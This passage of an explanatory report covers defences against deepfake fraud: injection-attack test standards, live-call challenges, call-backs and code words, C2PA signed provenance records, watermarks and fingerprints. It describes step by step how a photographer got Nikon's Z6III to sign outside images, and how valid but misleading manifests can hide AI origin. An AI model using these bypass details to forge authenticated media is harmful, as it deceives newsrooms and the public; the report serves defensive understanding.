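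Standards for testing against injection attacks are newer than those for presentation attacks. The European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) in 2024. The specification covers data that an attacker inserts between the camera and the software that processes the picture. Testers need to consider both the fake content and the method of inserting it, because a system that detects a crude deepfake might still let an attacker insert a better one.

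The international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development, with publication planned for 2027 according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The EAB expects the new standard to weight attacks by difficulty. According to ISO's entry for the working draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, laboratories will also test whether systems accept legitimate users. This test matters because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

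Both documents exclude the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. A system can therefore pass the injection test without anyone having examined the chip its attestation depends on. A buyer would need separate evidence of the chip's security.

### Challenges during a live call

An employee on a video call with a supposed finance director has no document to inspect and usually no attestation from the other person's device, but can still set a challenge. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking a suspicious caller to do a task that is easy for a person but hard for a live deepfake, then using software to check the response for errors.

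*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed this idea for voice calls. Its system checks whether the response sounds real, whether the voice still belongs to the same person, whether the caller performed the task, and whether the response came in time. Without the identity and task checks, an attacker could switch off the voice changer for a moment or ignore the request and keep talking normally.

The choice of task matters. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) suggests asking callers to repeat random phrases. This exposes a recording, but a live voice changer can convert whatever the attacker says. A sung line might be harder to convert, at least until developers train voice changers to handle singing.

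GOTCHA, a 2024 study of video calls, tested challenges on recordings of 47 people and found that the challenges visibly degraded deepfakes. Its deepfake tools dated from 2022, as Firc, Drtil and colleagues point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). Their own test was newer but smaller. Six volunteers took part in 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions in which one of two public face-swap tools changed their faces live. The researchers fed the altered video into the system through a virtual camera.

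In each session, people sat still for two seconds and then performed five or more random actions, such as turning their heads, smiling or covering part of their faces. A face swap can fail during these actions because the software has to draw an unusual angle or the boundary between a hand and a cheek. An existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on either tool had an AUC of 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the actions.

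Of the actions, head turns seemed to help detection most, although the differences were within the range of chance. Facial expressions brought no clear improvement. Covering the face made one tool harder to detect, reducing the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840, probably because that tool had a feature for keeping hands and other objects in front of the swapped face. A challenge that worked against older tools may therefore help an attacker who uses a newer one.

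Response time also helped distinguish attackers from genuine users. Genuine users typically completed an action in 3.1 seconds, while attackers took 3.6 seconds with one tool and 4.0 with the other. A session's average response time separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.732. Some of the delay came from the computer, so faster hardware would shrink it. A slow connection could also make an honest caller look suspicious.

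The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 32. With so few attacks, the true rate of accepting them could be close to 10%, which would lower the ratio to about 9. The figures exclude sessions in which someone ran out of time.

Because fake calls are rare, most callers who fail a challenge would be genuine. A failure should therefore lead to another check rather than an accusation.

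### Arup, Ferrari and later frauds

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other executives. *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026) quotes a security specialist as saying, "Nobody on that call was real except the employee." The employee had reportedly been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction but found the call reassuring. The fraud was discovered when the employee later checked with head office.

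An attempt against Ferrari failed that July. According to press reports, an executive received WhatsApp messages and then a phone call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The cloned voice was convincing, but the caller hung up when the executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

The Arup employee recognized several faces and voices, but one group of attackers supplied them all, so the extra participants added almost no evidence. The Ferrari executive asked for a fact from outside the call. His attackers could clone Vigna's voice from public recordings, but finding out about a private conversation was much harder.

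The question was not foolproof. If the attackers had been reading Vigna's messages, they might have known about the book. A genuine chief executive could also forget the title, so a wrong answer should lead to a call-back.

Later cases show how attackers can impersonate a second person to make the first impersonation more believable. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports the allegation that the group imitated the voices or images of both company executives and lawyers at major firms between 2024 and 2026. If an employee took the lawyer's call as confirmation of the executive's request, both the request and the confirmation would have come from the same group. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, notes that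 the fake lawyer also gave a reason not to ask anyone else. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

A senior person can be the target too. In September 2026, *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Fideuram, an Italian private bank, had lost nearly €100 million after its chairman mistakenly believed he was talking to a lawyer. To expose this fraud, someone would have had to contact the lawyer's office independently. Checking with the chairman would not have worked, because he believed the request was genuine.

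### Call-backs and code words

The simplest defence is to end the conversation and call the person back. CaraComp's *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026) recommends doing this before moving any money, using a number you already have. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, but this advice doesn't depend on its product.

The value of a call-back depends on where the employee got the phone number. Suppose a call to the number on file reaches the executive and confirms a genuine request 90% of the time, and attackers can intercept the call and confirm a fraudulent request 1% of the time. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that the request is genuine by 90. If the employee instead takes the number from the suspicious email, the attackers will answer and confirm the request nearly every time, so a confirmation provides no useful evidence that it is genuine.

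A code word doesn't depend on which phone the person uses. Two people agree on the word in advance, preferably face to face. If they choose it at random from a list of 2,000, an attacker with one guess has a one in 2,000 chance of getting it right, however good the voice clone is.

But saying a code word reveals it. An attacker could call the real executive while posing as the employee, ask for the word and then use it on the employee. Changing the word after each use doesn't help if the attacker uses it first. It is safer to give each person a different word and to use the words only after a call-back. People also forget words they rarely need, so a company needs a fallback other than trusting the caller's face.

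The table shows what an attacker who already controls the original call or message would need in order to defeat a second check.

| Second check | What the attacker also needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| More faces on the same call | More deepfakes | Whenever the attacker runs the call |
| A video call that the sender arranges | A live deepfake | Whenever the attacker sends the invitation |
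| A lawyer whom the caller introduces | Another false identity | When the lawyer's contact details come from the caller |
| A call to a number already on file | Control of that number or phone | When the attacker has taken over the number or changed the file |
| A question about a private event | Knowledge of the event | When the attacker reads the person's messages |
| A code word agreed in person | The word | When someone has revealed it |

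To pass the first three checks, an attacker mainly needs better or more fakes, which are getting cheaper to make. Passing the others takes a phone number or a piece of information that a generator can't supply. Those checks can still fail together, because someone who has taken over an executive's phone may receive the call-back, read the messages about a private event and find the code word in a notes app.

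A company can reduce this risk for large payments by requiring two people to approve each one, after each has contacted the requester's office separately. A deadline or a demand for secrecy should not excuse anyone from calling, because attackers can invent both. A call-back may delay a genuine payment by a few minutes, but it may permanently stop a fraud that depends on the money moving before anyone checks.

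## Signed records of where a file came from

A phone that can prove the state of its software to a bank can also sign the pictures it takes. But a picture may pass through an editor's laptop, a messaging app and several social media accounts before a newsroom sees it. Any of these can damage or discard the signed record. C2PA, the main format for such records, draws on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin from the BBC and Microsoft.

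### From the shutter to the newsroom

If a photographer with a signing camera takes a picture on the street an hour after the explosion, the camera first computes a hash, a fixed-length number derived from the file's bytes. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. C2PA calls this link between a record and a file a hard binding.

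Next, the camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time it was taken. It puts the hash and the assertions into the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key.

RSA, a widely used signature method, can be shown with very small numbers. Say the camera has to sign the number 4, its secret key is 7 and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. The camera raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the number in the record. If someone has changed that number to 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Real keys are so long that working out the secret number from the public ones is impractical.

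A valid signature shows only that somebody had the signing key. A certificate, the same kind that secures websites, links the key to a company or product. Validation software trusts the certificate if the authority that issued it is on the C2PA Trust List. The list dates from version 2.0 of the standard in January 2024, and any certificate authority that meets C2PA's policy can join (C2PA, 2025). A separate service can add a signed timestamp.

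When a picture editor crops the photograph, its bytes change and the hard binding no longer matches. Compliant editing software then computes a new hash, lists the crop as an edit, and adds a second manifest that refers to the camera's. C2PA's security guidance calls the newest manifest the active one, and only its binding can be tested against the file. A newsroom that has only the cropped copy therefore depends on the editing software to link it to the photographer's original.

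*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes three steps in the newsroom's own check. The software first looks for a signed manifest in the file. It then checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate traces back to a trust list. Finally, it recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

### What a valid signature proves

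If the file passes, someone with access to the key signed this record, and nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since. But a valid signature does not certify that the assertions were true when the signer made them, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A signed record also doesn't establish what a picture shows. Sony, which sells signing software for its cameras, warns on the product page for its *Camera Authenticity Solution* that the service verifies how a photo was created, not whether the claims about it are true. Signed records are more useful for catching old pictures with new captions. If a caption says a photo was taken this morning, a signed capture date from last year shows that the caption is false, unless the camera's clock was wrong.

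A valid camera signature could be stronger evidence that a picture is real than a pass on most other checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the real pictures a newsroom receives have a valid signature, and one fake in 10,000 does. A valid signature then multiplies the odds that a picture is real by 1,000. But if forgers find a way to get one fake in 50 signed, it multiplies the odds by only 5. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how hard it is to get a fake signed, and the cryptography is only part of what makes that hard.

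### Who signs, and who keeps the record

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023. Young and colleagues also list Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, Nikon's Z6III and Google's Pixel 10 phones, and Sony supports signing on several of its Alpha and FX cameras. A picture taken with one of these models may still lack a signed record. As of December 2026, Sony's signing licence costs $24.99 a year and covers still images but not video.

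In a survey that Nemecek and colleagues cite, 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels and 38% had adequate watermarks. The survey predates this year's disclosure laws, so the current shares are probably higher.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove signed records of a file's origin. The *Washington Post* generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. According to the account in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube displayed any indication of the video's origin.

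Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in March 2026. It posted more than 200 images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. The table shows how much of this material they labelled.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
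| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit the previous October. Some failures began with the generator, since Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI site. Results could be much better when the generator did add them. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

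These tests measured different things. A platform can read a record, add an AI label and then discard the record, which may be enough to warn viewers about a generated image. But this doesn't help the photographer in the street, who needs the record to show where a real picture came from.

Even if a platform kept the manifest, it would usually compress the upload, which changes the bytes and breaks the hard binding. The platform would have to check the original manifest on arrival and then sign a new one for the compressed copy. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this. They also recommend watermarks that can lead a verifier back to a stripped manifest.

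### The Nikon Z6III

A false record is worse than a missing one, which only leaves the verifier where they started. The best-documented case of false records began on 27 August 2025, when Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign pictures. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera.

A week later the photographer Adam Horshack published a way around it in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera's multiple-exposure mode blends two pictures into one. The user can choose a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) from the memory card as the first picture, and the camera accepts raw files from any Z6III.

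Horshack had two of these cameras, only one of which could sign pictures. He made a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack", photographed it with the ordinary camera and moved the memory card to the signing one. He set that camera to combine two exposures by keeping the brighter of the two at each point. He selected the existing picture as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. Because the second was black, the result looked identical to the first. The signing camera then attached its credentials to the result, even though the other camera had photographed the graphic.

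Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* describes how Horshack went further. He wrote software that converts an ordinary image into Nikon's raw format, and inserted the converted data into a genuine raw file. He used it on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, which came out in two tones because he had not yet written a full colour conversion. The camera signed the picture, and an online verification tool accepted the signature.

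The second test was more serious than the first because the signed picture was an exact digital copy. Anyone can get a picture of a screen signed by pointing a signing camera at it, but a photographed monitor may leave patterns or reflections, and this copy had none. Horshack had found an ordinary camera feature that let him feed in a picture from outside without breaking the cryptography, much as a virtual camera does in an injection attack on a bank.

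Later that month Nikon told registered owners by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost their records too. C2PA lets an authority revoke the signatures made after a given time and keep the earlier ones valid, which works when someone steals a key on a known date. Nikon's flaw had existed since the launch, so there was no earlier period whose signatures could be trusted.

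The suspension also had gaps. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that owners who already had a certificate could keep signing as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud. Horshack's pictures failed validation if someone made the software check for revoked certificates. The available tools did not do this by default, and Nikon did not control them. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change the default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

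The problem has taken much longer to fix than to discover. In August 2026, the signing service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### Revoked certificates and altered details

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed using a Nikon certificate that has since been revoked. They date the revocation to November 2025, although PetaPixel had described it as done in September. More than six months after the November date, Adobe's validation tool still reported the signature as valid. Verifieddit, another approved tool, reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

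C2PA made these checks optional to protect privacy. Software can check only by asking the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal to the authority what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have software download a list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the standard forbids such lists. C2PA also lets signers attach proof that the certificate was good when they signed. That would not have exposed the pug image, because Nikon had not yet revoked any certificates.

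The same study found other details that an attacker could alter without breaking the signature:

- **The timestamp.** Nothing in the signed data refers to it, so an attacker can remove it and get another. An honest timestamping service gives only the current time, so the likely use is to make an old picture look recent.
- **The location.** The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that people can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the GPS position. Golaszewski and colleagues changed it, and an approved tool displayed the false location without a warning.

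Signed records can also stop validating without an attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. C2PA's security guidance says manifests can be validated indefinitely, even after a certificate expires. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a signature that lasts only a year is not enough.

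Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggested changes, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. Their conclusion is right for anyone who would accept a green tick as proof. A newsroom that checks for itself whether a signing certificate has been revoked, and can call the photographer, is in a better position because the signature is only one of its checks.

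### Photographing a screen

A camera that signs its photos will also sign a forger's photo of a fake image on a monitor. The signed record is accurate, because that camera did take that picture at that time. Secure hardware doesn't prevent this kind of forgery, just as device attestation doesn't stop an attacker from holding an unmodified phone up to a screen.

Depth data, which liveness checks also use, can help distinguish a real scene from a picture on a flat monitor. Sony's cameras record information when they take a photo, and Sony's verification service uses it to test whether the subject was three-dimensional. The service can include the result in a report that the photographer shares by web link.

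The test is less useful for distant scenes, such as a column of smoke several kilometres away, because the camera has very little depth to measure. A forger might also try placing real objects in front of the screen. Newsrooms would need independent error rates, like those for liveness checks, to calculate how strongly a pass suggests that a picture is authentic. Secure hardware needs to protect the depth reading as well as the picture, since a forger who could insert a false reading would not need a three-dimensional scene.

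### False statements and misleading true ones

The signer can also lie or leave something out. C2PA doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture, so a generated image can have a valid record that mentions only an edit. A signature from a news agency with a reputation to lose is therefore better evidence than one from an unknown app, even if both certificates are valid.

An accurate record can also mislead. In a scenario from Young and colleagues, an attacker opens a genuine photograph in an AI editor and makes a trivial change, such as erasing a mark on a wall. The software correctly signs a record that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, the photograph looks fake, and anyone it embarrasses has an excuse to dismiss it. Young and colleagues recommend showing a small copy of the original and marking the changed area so that viewers can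 judge whether the edit matters.

### Why Microsoft distrusts offline devices

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its doubts about cameras that sign their files are worth taking seriously. Young and colleagues define high-confidence authentication as verifying claims about a file's origin and changes with certainty, under defined conditions. They conclude that this isn't feasible when a conventional offline device, such as an ordinary camera or sound recorder, adds the signed record.

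They argue that whether a signed manifest can be trusted depends on who controls the machine that signs it. In a data centre, the administrators who run the signing service have good reason to protect it and can keep outsiders away from the keys. The owner of a laptop can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Even if a chip prevents the owner from copying the key, another program may be able to use the chip to sign something false. The signature will be valid and the picture unchanged since signing, but the manifest's assertions may be wrong.

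Phones are easier to secure than laptops because Android and iOS isolate the signing software from other apps and support the kind of attestation that banks use. Camera security varies, since some expensive models may have protected chips that cheap ones lack.

Microsoft sells cloud services and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, and the Nikon flaw fits it. This is awkward for newsrooms, because the most reliable records can now come from cloud services that state that AI made a picture, while a person filming a real explosion is using the kind of device Microsoft trusts least.

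C2PA responds by grading the signers. Its conformance programme, which approves products and certificate authorities, has two assurance levels. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that the certificate authority writes the level into each certificate so software can read it. A product's design sets the highest level it can have, but an individual device may get a lower one. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the top level, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Version 2.3 of the standard lets certificates for offline signing reflect how secure the device was.

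Grading is a sensible idea, but the products need better inspection before they are graded. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reported that when the programme started, companies declared their own compliance with the requirements. Applicants must submit documents about their security design and answer questions from staff, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that nobody examines the product's source code or tests how it works. The Pixel's unprotected location data suggests that even the top level doesn't guarantee that every displayed detail is reliable.

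Users may never see the level. Young and colleagues found no guidance on how to display it, and expect platforms to differ. Some might show the level, while others might hide records with a low one.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Two laws now require AI companies to mark what their systems generate. One is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, and European Commission guidance sets out a delay for systems that were already on the market. The other is California's AI Transparency Act, which applies to AI providers with at least a million users. Its later duties extend to platforms and cameras.

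| Date | Law | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of newly launched AI systems | Mark output in a machine-readable form |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large AI providers | Add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and publish a detector |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of older AI systems | Mark output in a machine-readable form |
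| January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it |
| January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

The EU's grace period ended this week. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 of the AI Act also requires some users of AI systems to disclose deepfakes. In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can comply, and 82 companies have signed the part about marking.

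Early compliance was poor. After the August deadline, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large AI providers. Seven providers did not appear to have one, and of the six detectors they found, only one correctly identified every image from its own company's generator.

The laws do little to stop a determined forger. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the marks, so a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is real. California also requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because skilled attackers can remove even the best current marks.

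California's platform rule could be the most useful, because it addresses the stage at which most records disappear. But it covers any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, so Young and colleagues fear that platforms will display ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records. A false date might then look official because the law required a platform to show it.

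### Real footage with no record

Unsigned pictures may look more suspicious as signed records become common. WITNESS raised this problem in a March 2025 article, *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*. People who film human-rights abuses may have footage without a signed record because they own an old phone, live under an internet blackout or have to send it through an app that strips the record. Young and colleagues share the concern and expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned material.

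A likelihood ratio shows when that scepticism is justified. Suppose that 90% of real pictures from one country have a camera's signature, and one fake in 1,000 does. A missing signature then divides the odds that a picture is real by about 10. In another country, only 5% of real pictures are signed, so a missing signature lowers the odds by about 5%. If a viewer starts at even odds and applies the first country's figure to a witness's picture from the second, the probability that the picture is real drops to 9%, when it should be about 49%.

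Signed records may not deter forgers unless people treat unsigned files with some distrust. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that anyone can remove the record from an AI-generated picture before posting it. To discourage this, a platform would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which would be fair only if every real picture had a record and other websites preserved it. Because platforms strip so many records themselves, such a rule would currently punish photographers for something the platforms did.

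The proposed remedies are meant to keep a missing record from counting for or against a file. Young and colleagues suggest that validation tools could eventually show a result such as "provenance cannot be asserted" for unsigned files, which would then be judged on other evidence. They also want the public to learn why genuine footage may have no record, and investigators to have access to weaker signals that could mislead the general public.

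Another remedy is to let more people sign their files. Young and colleagues call for secure signing on widely available devices that work with little or no internet access. The record doesn't have to name the photographer. An earlier version of the C2PA guidance allowed the signer to be anonymous, pseudonymous or a device. But a precise time and place can still lead the police to the photographer, so people in danger need to be able to remove those details without invalidating the rest of the record. Golaszewski and colleagues propose using additional signatures for this, instead of leaving the location unprotected from the start.

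## Comparing signed records with watermarks and fingerprints

Signed records are easily lost because they are stored alongside the picture in a file, and a screenshot copies only the picture. An invisible watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file, and software can compute it again from any copy. A company that uses all three methods also lets verifiers check the results against each other, because they should agree.

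### Writing and reading a watermark

A simple watermark could store one bit in 100,000 pixels. The encoder (the software that adds the mark) randomly splits the pixels into two equal groups and keeps the split secret. To store a 1, it makes the first group brighter by one level, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the second group darker by one, which is too small a change to see. To store a 0, it swaps the groups. In an unmarked picture, the two groups' average brightness typically differs by about 0.3 of a level, so anyone who knows the split can detect a gap of 2. Because the signal is spread across so many pixels, compression or an added logo usually weakens it without erasing it.

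Current systems use neural networks to choose the pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains an encoder f and a decoder g, which reads the mark. In simplified form, training minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x, c))), c), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture and c is the payload, or hidden message. The encoder adds c to x, then τ damages the result at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it. The penalty ℓ rises when the decoder misreads the message. The condition keeps d, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, within a limit ε. Raising the limit makes the mark easier to read after damage but easier to see. A longer message is harder to recover.

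The decoder outputs bits even for an unmarked picture, so a verifier needs a threshold for how many must match. Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta with a 256-bit payload, and counted the mark as present if at least 192 bits (75%) were correct. In an unmarked picture, about 128 would match by chance. If the bits behaved like fair coin tosses, fewer than one unmarked picture in a trillion would reach 192. Gowal and colleagues warn that decoded bits don't behave this way, so they set their thresholds by testing large numbers of unmarked pictures.

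### Looking up a fingerprint

To compute a fingerprint, a program can shrink the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. This gives a 64-bit code. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The verifier searches a database for codes close to the suspect file's.

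A fingerprint search can find only pictures that somebody has registered. It also produces more false matches as the database grows. Suppose an unrelated picture has a one in a billion chance of matching any single entry. About one search in a thousand would give a false match with a million entries, while each search would give about 100 false matches with 100 billion entries. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time.

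The table compares the three methods.

| | Signed record | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | In the file, beside the picture | In the pixels or sound | In a database |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often still readable | Often still matches |
| What a positive result shows | Who signed the file, and that its protected parts haven't changed | A particular system probably marked this picture or an earlier version | The picture closely resembles a registered one |
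| Common causes of error | False or missing statements by the signer | Removal, copying or heavy editing | Chance matches and missing entries |

A small edit can change the meaning of a picture without affecting its watermark or fingerprint. If someone erases a pistol from a man's hand, all of the fingerprint's 64 squares may stay on the same side of the average brightness, and only the hash in the signed record would reveal the edit.

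### What SynthID can and can't tell a verifier

The fact-checkers in earlier sections used SynthID, Google's watermark, more than any other. Google had added it to more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to company figures in Rijo (2026), *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. SynthID also marks sound by altering its frequencies.

Until recently, verifiers had to know which tool to use, because Google's Gemini app could detect only Google's marks and OpenAI's website only OpenAI's. In October 2026 Google opened a single detector to the public (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). It detects marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally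 available for all*, 2026).

The site's terms set daily limits and ban bulk checking by software, so a newsroom can test a clip by hand but can't run its whole incoming feed through it. The site deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours, which may matter to a reporter with a confidential source.

The detector returns one of two answers. "Watermark detected" means that a participating AI tool probably made or edited the file. For video and sound, the site also shows which segments carry the mark. "Watermark not detected" means only that the detector found no confident signal. The file may be real, it may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or editing may have damaged the mark. EBU Spotlight warns that heavy filters and photographs of a screen can hide the watermark, and advises looking for a cleaner copy of the picture.

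Google publishes no error rates for the public detector, but Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common changes, including crops, rotations and filters, at their harshest settings. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, the detector found 99.72% of the marked ones, compared with 83.37% for the best rival. Combinations of several changes were the hardest, and SynthID-O found 98.06% of the marks in those tests. These are Google's own results, and the changes represent everyday handling of pictures, not deliberate attacks.

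At those rates, a clean result would be strong evidence if every fake carried the mark. It would occur for 99.9% of real pictures and 0.28% of fakes, multiplying the odds that a picture is real by about 360. But if half of all fakes came from generators that don't use SynthID, it would multiply the odds by only about 2. Improving the detector would barely change this figure, because half the fakes would still have no mark to detect.

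A positive result is much stronger evidence. Even if only half of fakes carry the mark, finding it multiplies the odds that AI made or edited the picture by about 500.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out what a verifier could conclude from all three methods together. They assumed that a company creates and signs a picture in a secure data centre, adds a watermark containing a reference number, and stores a fingerprint. The company also keeps a copy of the manifest, which a verifier can find through either the number or the fingerprint.

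The manifest attached to a file can be missing, match the file's hash or fail to match it. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five possible results each. For example, a watermark may be undetectable, or it may lead to a stored manifest that doesn't match the file. The three checks can in theory produce 75 combinations of results, and Young and colleagues list 60 that could arise from known attacks and errors.

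| Confidence in the file's origin and history | Combinations |
|---|---|
| High | 20 |
| Low | 10 |
| Lowest | 18 |
| Nothing can be asserted | 12 |

These counts are not probabilities. Most files online today have no signed record, so most checks end in the bottom row.

All 20 high-confidence combinations depend on an exact match between the file's hash and a signed manifest, and there are only two ways to get that match.

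**Through the attached manifest.** In sixteen combinations, the manifest in the file passes the signature and hash checks described in the previous section, so the software can stop checking. These include some combinations in which the watermark has been lost or the fingerprint search finds nothing.

If someone deletes the manifest without changing the picture, the software can still check the file through the watermark. It reads the watermark's reference number, finds the stored manifest and compares the hash recorded there with the file's. A match shows that the file is an exact copy of the signed picture. The software uses this method for four combinations. In two, the file has no manifest, and in the other two it has one that doesn't match, perhaps because an attacker replaced the original.

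The second route has limited use on social media because a platform that removes the manifest usually compresses the picture too, so the hash no longer matches. The watermark and fingerprint may still lead to the same stored manifest, but Young and colleagues rate this combination as low confidence. The verifier knows that the picture derives from one the company signed, but not whether someone has since edited a person out of it.

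One recommendation is that public tools show only high-confidence results. That seems sensible, but the confidence ratings indicate only whether the file and its stated history are exactly as the signer left them. A journalist who just wants to know whether AI was involved can learn that from a watermark alone, as fact-checkers did with the fake pictures of Nicolás Maduro's capture.

High confidence also doesn't mean that the signer told the truth, and the software doesn't check the watermark once a manifest validates. An attacker could sign somebody else's watermarked picture, giving it a matching manifest and a watermark that leads to a different manifest that doesn't match. Young and colleagues don't include this case in their 60 combinations, though they say the list isn't exhaustive.

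### The Integrity Clash

In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues published a test of a similar conflict, which they call the Integrity Clash. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a freely downloadable model, and added the Pixel Seal watermark to identify them as AI-made. They then signed two copies of each image, one with an honest manifest and one with a misleading one. In the honest manifest, they recorded that Stable Diffusion XL had created the picture. In the misleading one, they recorded that a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" had edited it, and left out the field for an AI origin.

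C2PA allows signers to leave out that field, so the researchers didn't need to break any cryptography. All 500 misleading manifests were valid. The decoder also found the watermark in every picture, reading at least 97.3% of the bits correctly. On unmarked copies it averaged 50.2%, about what guessing would give.

Each check therefore passed, but the two results contradicted each other. Nemecek and colleagues uploaded one of the pictures with each manifest to the public Content Credentials Verify website. The site, which didn't look for the watermark, described the picture as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one.

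They sort the possible results into four quadrants:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | Silent zone: neither method gives any information | Fragile provenance: only the watermark shows the picture's origin |
| **Valid manifest** | Authenticated content: only the manifest gives information | Verified synthetic if the manifest discloses AI; authenticated fake if it doesn't |

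Their joint audit follows from this table. Software validates the manifest, checks whether it discloses AI use and reads the watermark. If the manifest is valid and doesn't mention AI but the watermark is present, the software reports an authenticated fake.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the audit on seven versions of each of the 500 pictures, 3,500 files in all. For three versions, they damaged the watermarked pictures with compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot before adding the misleading manifest. The decoder still read at least 90% of the bits in every picture. The audit classified all 3,500 files correctly, including 2,000 authenticated fakes.

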